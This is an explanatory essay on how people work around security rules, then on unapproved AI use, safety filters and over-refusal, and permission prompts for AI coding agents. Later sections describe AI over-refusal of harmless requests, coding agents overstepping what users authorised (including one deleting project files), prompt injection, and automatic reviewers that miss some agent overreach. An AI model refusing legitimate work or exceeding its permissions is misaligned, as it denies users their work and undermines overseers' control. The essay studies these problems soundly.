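*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) draws on 126 interviews at the American and British offices of an energy company. Half the employees shared passwords when a colleague needed access to a system, because getting the permissions changed "would take ages". 53% had used their own unencrypted USB drives to pass on data they considered sensitive.

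The researchers then surveyed 1,256 employees about hypothetical situations. In one, a group with a deadline has to share a large set of files, but some members lack permission to open them, and getting it takes about a week. The most common choice, at 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to everyone on the group's mailing list. The people who chose this rated its severity as a policy breach at four out of five. In their comments, most respondents described missing the deadline as certain and serious, and a security breach as a possibility.

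This is close to how Herley thinks users reason. But all four options in the survey broke the rules, so it can't show how many people would have waited the week.

### Shadow security

Many employees who break a rule still try to protect the data. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) draws on 118 interviews at a large multinational company, apparently mostly the same ones as in the 2013 paper. Every participant knew the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When staff found an official rule unworkable, they often replaced it with a weaker one of their own, a practice the researchers call shadow security.

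One employee had no encrypted drive, so he copied files with an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. He admitted this "isn't perfect but it's quicker, easier than having to follow the policy". Another 37 people wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and tried to keep the paper safe. Twelve kept working files on their laptops because the connection to the company network was too slow. Another employee's outside contacts couldn't get documents past the company's filter, so he asked them to disguise the file type. He said this was the first trick anyone had taught him.

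Managers let much of this happen. Fifty-seven participants learned about security from their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight people said that they had reported security problems but that nobody seemed to take notice.

These counts are a poor guide to how common each workaround is, partly because they depend heavily on how researchers sort the answers. The 2013 paper reports that half the staff shared passwords, while the 2014 paper uses a narrower category and counts only 13 people, who described colleagues using other people's accounts because their own took too long to set up. The participants were also the first 120 people to respond to a notice in the company newsletter, and each received about $40. Such volunteers may care more about security than their colleagues, or have more complaints about it.

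### Workarounds in hospitals

Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and shadowed clinicians for *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*. They found passwords on sticky notes throughout hospitals and clinics. Whole units shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the machine. Staff wrote the code for an emergency supply room on its door in case a colleague forgot it when a patient needed something inside.

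Clinicians also got around automatic log-outs. At one hospital, a sensor ended the session when the user walked away, so staff put Styrofoam cups over the sensors. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. A physician elsewhere complained that a dictation system logged him out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into. He estimated he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in.

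Some systems made it hard to log out properly. One blocked a nurse from logging in if she had left a session open on another computer, and didn't clearly show which computer. A nurse who discovered this on her way into surgery had to take off her sterile gown or shout for a colleague to log her out. At another hospital, nurses had to record the minute a patient entered the operating room, which was two minutes' walk from their computer. On paper, they had written the current time plus two minutes. The new system rejected future times, so they left themselves logged in, turned off the monitor, and came back later to enter the time.

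Koppel and colleagues say that workarounds are the norm in healthcare, but they collected examples, some from medical discussion lists and earlier research, and didn't count how often each one occurred. They also didn't measure whether patients did better because of the workarounds. Their fieldwork is most useful for explaining why people use workarounds. Someone who has watched a nurse prepare for surgery can see what the log-out rule would require of her, while a record of computer logins would show only that her session had stayed open.

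### Saving effort and getting the job done

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse distinguish workarounds that only save time from those an employee needs to finish a task. The difference affects what an employer can learn from a broken rule.

| Workaround | If the employee had followed the rule | What the employer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Using an unencrypted drive because it is faster | The transfer would have taken longer | Staff think the delay outweighs the risk |
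| Using an unencrypted drive because the company's encrypted one is too small | The files wouldn't have fitted | The company has issued the wrong drive |
| Borrowing colleagues' logins until an account arrives four months later | A new team member couldn't have used the systems | Accounts take too long to set up |
| Leaving a session open to record when a patient reaches surgery | The record would have been wrong or missing | The system doesn't suit the way nurses move patients |

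In the first row, the employee may be right about the risk or may have misjudged it, and the employer needs loss figures to find out. In the other three, even the most careful employee would have broken the rule. The breach therefore shows that the rule doesn't fit the work, but it isn't evidence of the employee's attitude to security. Punishment could stop the workaround only if it stopped the work too. For people who write rules but don't have to spend time following them, such workarounds may be the clearest sign that something is wrong.

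Convenient and necessary workarounds overlap in practice. Logging in once takes the dictating physician a minute and is only an inconvenience, but logging in around 90 times a day takes time from his patients. Employees also have an incentive to call a convenient workaround a necessary one. An employer can check whether a workaround is necessary by having the person who wrote the rule try to do the job while following it.

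### The case for enforcement

Workarounds do cause harm. Koppel and colleagues describe a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. They also cite earlier research in which doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a colleague had left another patient's record open on the computer. This shortcut saved the colleague a few seconds but put patients at risk.

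Staff often misunderstand the protection they improvise. Employees at the energy company thought deleting a file from a USB drive destroyed it, although deleted files are easy to recover. They also believed the Windows password protected everything on their laptops, so they carried sensitive files on trains. Few considered that a personal USB drive could bring malicious software into the company.

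Experience doesn't correct these mistakes, because each person sees few breaches. Suppose sharing a password has a 1% chance a year of leading to a breach. An employee who does it for ten years has a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and will reasonably conclude that sharing passwords is safe. If 5,000 of her colleagues do the same, the company can expect 50 breaches a year. Widespread workarounds also make attacks harder to spot, as Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse point out, since an intruder who uses a borrowed login looks like any other employee.

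These are good reasons for an employer to want its rules obeyed, but punishment is hard to use when nearly everyone breaks them. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse mention a company that publicly threatens instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules, but would have to dismiss half its workforce every month if it carried out the threat. The researchers would first fix the unworkable rules, then visibly punish people who abuse the trust placed in them. This order seems right, because breaches are easier to notice and to punish fairly when most people can comply.

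### What makes staff comply

In the 2014 interviews, 56 of the 118 participants named communication about security as the main reason they behaved securely. Twenty-one mentioned past incidents, and 20 mentioned their colleagues. A member of one team swapped the mouse buttons and turned the display upside down on any computer left unlocked. Nineteen participants said they complied because a rule took little effort or came with something they had to do anyway. For example, people who had to share desks couldn't leave papers out overnight.

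Communication's first place on this list is weak evidence that it works best, because people may find it easier to remember being told something than to notice that their office layout has changed their habits. Telling people what to do had little effect in the randomised trials of phishing lessons, while changes to the layout of Chrome's warnings altered millions of decisions.

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse recommend changing equipment and procedures before running any campaign to educate staff. They suggest giving every employee an encrypted drive, providing enough network storage, using a single login for all systems, and granting urgent access without a wait of several days. These changes should reduce the need for workarounds, but the researchers had not yet tested whether they do.

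### How many employees use unapproved AI

Shadow IT means tools that employees use for work without their organisation's approval. Since 2023, the most prominent have been AI chatbots. Obeying a chatbot ban takes no effort, unlike obeying a password rule, but employees lose the time the chatbot would have saved them.

The largest academic survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. It found that 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Among AI users, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Using a public tool doesn't necessarily break a rule, since 41% of employees said their organisation had no policy on generative AI. But 44% of AI users admitted to breaking policy at least occasionally, and 56% had used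 AI without knowing whether it was allowed.

Estimates of secret AI use depend on what the survey asks. *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), by the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia, reviewed several studies in which 21% to 27% of workers used AI behind their manager's back, according to The Conversation's *Many Australians secretly use AI at work a new report shows* (2025). Salesforce's *AI is widespread in Australian workplaces but fragmentation is holding back impact* puts the figure at 56%. Salesforce sells AI products to employers, but its figure is also higher because it counts only people who already use AI and includes any tool the employer hadn't provided or approved, even if the manager knew about it.

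Papers also differ in how they report survey figures on secrecy. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that, in a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites the same survey for the claim that 53% of employees don't disclose their use to their employers. The first claim is weaker, because people who are reluctant to admit using AI may still admit it.

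### Why they hide it

Australian workers commonly said that using AI felt like cheating, or that they were afraid of seeming lazy. They are hiding a tool from colleagues who might think less of them, and may not be breaking any rule, so a policy that permits the tool won't necessarily persuade them to be open about it.

Some workers hide their AI use because their employer forbids it and they don't want to give up the benefit. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and some of them used it secretly. Three participants said they ran it on their own laptops instead of company machines. One described the choice as using AI covertly or being slower than colleagues. Another said he couldn't press a series of buttons to find a chat message while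 a meeting waited for him.

These participants used chatbots partly to keep up with sighted colleagues, so the ban burdened them more than it did other staff. One participant with a supervisory role had noticed people using AI and ignored it as long as they seemed responsible. Supervisors also ignore password sharing, and in both cases senior management is left believing that everyone obeys the rule.

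### Bans and approved tools

Employers have reason to worry about unapproved AI tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. It also cites IBM's 2025 study of breaches, in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. Breaches cost organisations with a lot of unapproved AI an average of $670,000 more. IBM sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. The AI may also not account for the whole difference in cost, because companies that lose track of their employees' AI tools may have other weaknesses in their defences.

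The danger is greater where mistakes can harm the public. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with critical infrastructure, lists drafting documents, writing code and supporting operational decisions among the reported uses of unapproved AI. An organisation can't check how a chatbot influenced a decision if it doesn't know anyone consulted one.

In a survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that about half of the employees who used AI had put company information or copyrighted material into a public tool. This was most common among people who said their organisation banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The two organisations suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

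These figures don't establish that, because they describe only people who use AI. Suppose that at a firm of 100 with no policy, 60 employees use it and a third of those, 20 people, upload things they shouldn't. At a firm of the same size with a ban, suppose only 20 use it and two-thirds of those, about 13 people, upload such things. The ban could then have reduced the number of people uploading them, even though the rate among users doubled. An employer may also, like Samsung, ban AI because its staff were already uploading secrets.

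Other evidence suggests that restrictions do stop some people. In the Melbourne survey, 27% of employees never used AI at work, and 14% of these said the tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees, a meaningful share given that only 6% reported a ban. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and found that employer restrictions often held back people who expected the tool to make them more productive.

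It is less clear whether their expectations were right. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that Danish workers said chatbots made them more productive, but that two years after ChatGPT's launch the tools had changed neither earnings nor recorded hours by more than 2%. Staff may have used the time they saved to do more or better work, or they may have saved less than they thought. As with the compliance budget, though, the benefit employees believe they get probably determines whether they obey a ban.

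Supplying an approved tool gives staff less reason to use a public one, but some still do. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of AI users used free public tools and 42% used their employer's, so at least 12% used both. Some may have had permission, and the survey can't show how many would have used public tools if their employer had supplied nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard found that most Danish employers in the occupations most exposed to AI now have their own chatbot initiatives. Users of approved tools can still have a reason to work around safeguards, since an approved AI agent may interrupt them with safety prompts that they can switch off.

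## What AI safety measures cost, and who notices

The physician who spent almost an hour and a half a day logging in could see that it took up his time. Someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot usually can't tell whether safety training made it worse, because the developer seldom releases a version without that training.

### Where the term comes from

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that an advanced AI takes longer to build if it has to be aligned, because the builders need extra code and testing and can't always do things the fastest way. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in which Paul Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

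According to a comment on *AI alignment landscape*, his post about the talk, he applied the tax only to getting an AI to try to do what people want, not to making it competent. A filter that stops a model from helping a terrorist would arguably fall outside this definition, since the model would otherwise be doing what its user wants. Today the term usually covers such filters too.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. The prompt lowered small models' scores on tests such as writing code, presumably by confusing them, but large models did about as well with it as without it.

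*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, development cost and delay before release. Leike guesses that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. The work took about nine months at first and about three later. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a safer model needs two attempts at every question to match a less safe model's single attempt, the performance tax is 100%.

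### Who pays

Safety measures have four main drawbacks once a model is in use. One is over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

| Cost | Who pays first | Can they see it? | Can they switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lost in safety training | Users, through worse answers | Rarely, since they have nothing to compare | No, unless they can download and retrain the model |
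| Over-refusal | Users with harmless requests | Usually | No, but they can rephrase or try another model |
| Computing and delay from filters | The developer | Yes, though users notice at most a higher price or a slower reply | Yes, but users can't |
| Permission prompts and other interruptions | Users, through lost time | Yes | Often, with one setting |

Users can deliberately avoid only the drawbacks they notice. Someone who is tired of permission prompts can turn them off. If safety training makes a model slightly worse at algebra, users may never suspect the cause, though they may still switch to a competitor's model that does better.

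### Capability lost in training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported the best-known early losses. Contractors wrote and ranked answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce the kind the contractors preferred. The resulting model, InstructGPT, scored lower than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training reduced all the losses and raised the common-sense score above GPT-3's, but reading and translation still lagged. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high "alignment tax", their term for such losses, would push people towards more capable but unaligned models.

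In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They trained one such model, s1.1-32B, for five rounds on 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The other, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal.

| s1.1-32B | AIME24 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 (maths) | Harmful answers |
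|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Safety training with SafeChain lowered the model's average score on the three tests by seven points, and training with DirectRefusal lowered it by 31. After DirectRefusal, the model scored lower on all three tests than the ordinary model it was made from, so it had lost everything it gained on them by learning to reason.

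The 31-point loss probably overstates how much performance a model must lose to become safer. DirectRefusal taught the model to think briefly as well as to refuse, and Huang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on equally short reasoning about harmless questions to separate the two effects. Some of the smaller losses are also uncertain. SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME24, for example, amounts to three of 30 problems.

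The results also varied between models. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point, while its harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes methods that use safety examples designed for reasoning models and another that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

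Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead restrict the changes that safety training can make. A layer of a model multiplies its input K by a table of weights W. If training changes the weights by Δ, the output becomes

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

and when ΔK = 0, the output stays the same. Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 ordinary questions about common sense, maths and code through the model and recorded K. They then removed from each training step the part that would have changed the output for those questions. The protection is approximate, because they ignored very small effects.

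On the model Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 13.8% to 0.5%, and none of the seven general scores fell by more than a tenth of a point. On Llama3-8B, the HarmBench rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, but the score for following instructions fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. The paper reports its largest loss as 2.67%, slightly less than this drop of 2.92 points.

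The choice of method makes a large difference. SafeRLHF, an older method, lowered Llama's score in primary-school maths from 75% to 52% and made the model far more willing to answer HarmBench's harmful requests. But none of the seven general tests was designed to measure over-refusal, so a model that had started refusing chemistry students' harmless questions could still have scored almost as well as before.

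### The tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a mathematical definition. As a model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving in another makes it better at a particular task. For a single task, the tax rate depends on the angle α between the two directions:

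tax rate = cos² α

Imagine the space as a flat map where north is safer, and suppose training can move the model ten steps. If east means better chemistry, the angle between the safety and chemistry directions is 90° and the tax rate is zero. Moving ten steps north makes the model ten units safer without affecting its chemistry.

Now suppose better chemistry lies 120° clockwise from north. Ten steps north then reduce chemistry by five units, because they lead partly away from it. The tax rate is 0.25. The developer can avoid this loss by heading 30° east of north, at right angles to the chemistry direction. Ten steps that way add 8.7 units of safety instead of ten and leave chemistry unchanged. Niu and colleagues' method does much the same in thousands of dimensions.

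Young's tax rate is a squared cosine, so it has no sign. If better chemistry lay 60° from north, ten steps north would improve chemistry by five units, yet the tax rate would still be 0.25. Young writes that at a rate of one, any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. That is true if the two directions are opposite, but the rate is also one when they are the same, and then safety and capability improve together. The rate therefore measures how closely the two are linked, and only the sign of the cosine shows whether safety reduces capability or improves it.

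The theory's most useful prediction is that, as models grow, the tax on arithmetic and translation will fade while the tax on chemistry and persuasive writing persists. Young argues that some of the overlap between safety and capability is accidental, because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. This part should shrink in larger models. The rest comes from the task itself, since advanced chemistry requires the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds.

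Young reports no experiments testing these predictions and acknowledges that earlier results would fit other theories equally well. One of those results fits Young's theory less well than the paper suggests. Young says Niu and colleagues found the largest losses in maths and coding, but the large drop was in following instructions, and no maths or coding score fell by as much as a point. The theory also takes the safety direction as given, so developers can't use it to check whether a model is learning the right kind of safety.

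### Filters and refusals

Safety training doesn't stop every harmful answer, so developers also use filters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

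*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces both the extra compute and the refusals. A check that takes very little compute screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of conversations. That would be about 500 refusals per million conversations, compared with 3,800 for the early version. Most of the 500 are probably false alarms, since few people ask for help with weapons.

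The new system uses a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which itself used about 50% more than the early version, so the new system needs roughly 4% as much computing as the early one. If the early version still added 23.7%, the new one would add about 1%. This estimate is rough because the classifiers were guarding different models. Both the early and new versions check an answer while the model is writing it, so users don't have to wait for a check after the answer is finished.

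Refusals are still common for some users, despite better filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched its Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic expected many false alarms, but it thought misuse could be catastrophic and wanted to release the model to people in other fields. Blocked questions went to a less capable model.

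Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. That allows a rate of up to 5%, 100 times the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' trial. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Fable 5's filters covered more topics and a session may include many requests. But they show that over-refusal depends on how cautious a developer chooses to be as well as how good its filters are.

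An average also hides which users are blocked. Suppose 4% of users are biologists, and the filter stops all of their sessions and nobody else's. The overall rate is only 4%, but the biologists can't use the model for their work. An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" set off the filter, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, and another user couldn't get help editing a CV for a job in software security.

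*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered. In a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself and 17.6% of those where the safeguards sent responses to the weaker model. The tasks sent to the weaker model may also have been harder, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference.

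The filters caused most of this trouble. In its report on Fable 5's testing, Anthropic found that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests in the areas covered by its usage policy. Anthropic's report on the later Fable 5.1 says the new model's filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. But Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, and it expects to keep blocking some harmless uses.

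Users can't always tell when a safeguard has been triggered. Interconnects notes that users were notified when they triggered Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters, but that safeguards against using the model to develop rival AI systems were less visible. A user who doesn't notice a safeguard may blame the model or her own question, and she won't know to take that one task elsewhere. According to Tech Jack Solutions, from 11 June 2026 Anthropic openly sent flagged requests to the weaker model and gave software developers a code identifying the refusal.

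### Why developers refuse too much

A developer has to decide how suspicious a request must be before a filter blocks it. Let p be the chance that the request is harmful, H the harm done by answering a harmful one, and R the loss to a legitimate user who is refused. Blocking does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × R

Suppose answering a harmful request does $10,000 of harm and blocking a harmless one costs the user $10. The filter should then block requests with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. But if the public blames the developer for all of the harm and the developer bears only a tenth of users' losses, a wrongly blocked request costs it only $1. The developer will then block requests with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

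In a hypothetical set of 5,000 requests, one is harmful. Blocking them all prevents $10,000 of harm but costs legitimate users about $50,000. The developer feels only $5,000 of that cost, so it blocks them. The same blame asymmetry leads a security officer to write too many password rules.

Developers can also make the opposite error. A developer that considers only its own losses will set H too low, because an epidemic started with a model's help would do far more damage than any company could pay for. Anthropic's caution about biology may therefore be closer to what society needs than its customers' complaints suggest. Competition also pushes developers to refuse less, because they bear more of R when customers leave. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market.

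### When safety makes a model more useful

The alignment tax can also be zero or negative. Raters for Ouyang and colleagues preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out, so alignment made it much easier to use. The falling test scores mattered less than they seemed to, because only about 18% of customers' use was classifying text and answering questions.

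Some later training has also raised scores. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, a method called BFPO made Qwen2.5-7B safer on all seven safety tests and raised its score in primary-school maths from 81.7% to 83.9%. But its score on olympiad problems fell by about 1.5 points, so the same training can improve performance on one task while reducing it on another. Definitions that treat the tax only as a loss leave out the gains. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, counts the tax as zero whenever reasoning stays the same or improves.

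Much of the disagreement is about what counts as safety. InstructGPT became more useful mainly because it learned to follow instructions, which almost every customer wants. Leike points out that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which could make the model less useful. A biology filter doesn't make the model more useful to a biologist, even if it benefits everyone else. The InstructGPT result is therefore a poor guide to whether people will tolerate filters.

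### What test scores can't show

A benchmark can't show whether the safety tax changes anyone's behaviour. Huang and colleagues' experiment with s1.1-32B involved no users, so it can't show whether people would stop using the model. Estimating how many customers a drop in scores would lose requires information about what people are trying to do. A seven-point loss in maths may not matter to someone who wants help with letters, while a single refused question may lead a biologist to switch to a competitor.

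A developer could learn more by randomly giving some users a stricter filter for harmless topics and recording how many rephrase their questions, give up or cancel their subscriptions. Google's engineers ran similar experiments with Chrome's warnings. A developer still couldn't see what users do with someone else's model after they leave.

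## Usage records of permission prompts in AI coding agents

The companies that make AI agents record how people answer permission prompts, the requests for approval that appear before an agent acts, much as browser makers record how people respond to warnings. Most of these records come from coding agents, which write software on a user's computer by reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results, often for many steps in a row. The average session in *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agents working on GitHub, contains 45.6 such actions.

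Unlike a chatbot, a coding agent can run the code it writes, so bad code can take effect without a person running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted, or it may misjudge what a command will affect. An attacker may have hidden instructions in something the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The model may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not see this in practice. The company's log of internal incidents includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted parts of a project from a shared server.

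Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every command and file change. Its users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so they get many requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One said that prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

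### How often users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for a task. About 62% of users had either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules so broad that they come close to allowing everything.

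The 97% approval rate can't establish that many users click by reflex, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If two prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a user who refuses both and a user who approves both could each approve 970 of the 1,000, because people also refuse requests for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another approach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer at OpenAI that examines every request sent to it and approves about 99%. A careful reviewer should approve nearly all requests if most actions are safe.

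The 39% figure shows that users don't accept whatever the agent proposes. But users who reject a plan probably want a different program, so these rejections are weak evidence about safety. A plan also deserves more of the user's time than a single command, because it shapes the whole task.

In March 2026, Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93%, so refusals fell from seven in 100 prompts to three in 100 within five months. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions. The group of people answering prompts also changed, because some users had switched to an automatic check that Anthropic launched that March. Neither article breaks the rate down by model or by user.

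The figures for switching prompts off also combine different behaviours. Someone who runs an agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it has little reason to keep prompts, and the 25% includes such sessions. The 62% includes both people who turned off every prompt and people who had only clicked "don't ask again" for commands. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let every action run in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some of them may have stopped approving actions in advance and instead watched the agent, interrupting when it went wrong.

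### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people read the prompts. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

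The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check allowed, and 110 would have got past both. If the testers had reviewed everything the check let through, the share caught would have risen by only about half a percentage point.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may have more than one explanation. The most obvious is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. But the testers who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random. Testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts also had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

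Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and published the study in the article announcing that Claude Code would stop asking for permission by default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people have clicked past browser warnings more readily in laboratories than when their own passwords were at stake. Developers working on their own projects would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%. They seem very unlikely to catch close to 89%, though, given that the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was not disguised as harmless.

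A high catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. In Anthropic's March tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overstepping, a higher miss rate than in the tester study, but the sample was very small.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live systems. If other users do the same,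 manual sessions contain more dangerous work and would show more harm even if people reviewed each action well.

### Independent experiments and surveys

Researchers who don't sell agents have found higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The table gives the results for participants who saw an ordinary prompt before each action.

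| Experiment | People who saw ordinary prompts | Unsafe or unauthorised requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People refused far more often when bad requests were common, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew that judging requests was their whole job, and some of Yan's unauthorised actions were mild, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight. Still, dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, so real users probably behave more like Anthropic's testers than like either of the smaller groups.

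Users approve unsafe requests partly because of how the prompt presents them. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless unless the user knows it contains the full invoices. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests. The figure fell to 32.5% when they also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24.2% when the prompt used the same facts to show the overall effect, though this further drop could be due to chance. This last prompt took twice as long to answer as the conventional one, and people using it refused slightly more legitimate requests.

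*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* offers some evidence that unclear prompts cause harm outside the laboratory. Among 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, 31 involved prompts that displayed a command but not its effect. Another 80 came from people who had let the agent run every action without asking for approval. The reports can't show how risky that setting is, because they leave out people who used it without any damage to their files.

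Letting users decide in advance did not help in Yan's experiment. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on each action individually.

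Surveys partly support the idea that developers pay more attention to riskier requests. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater control of the machine. About a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) likewise found that how people checked an agent's work depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Some also stopped checking without noticing, which is hard to describe as a choice.

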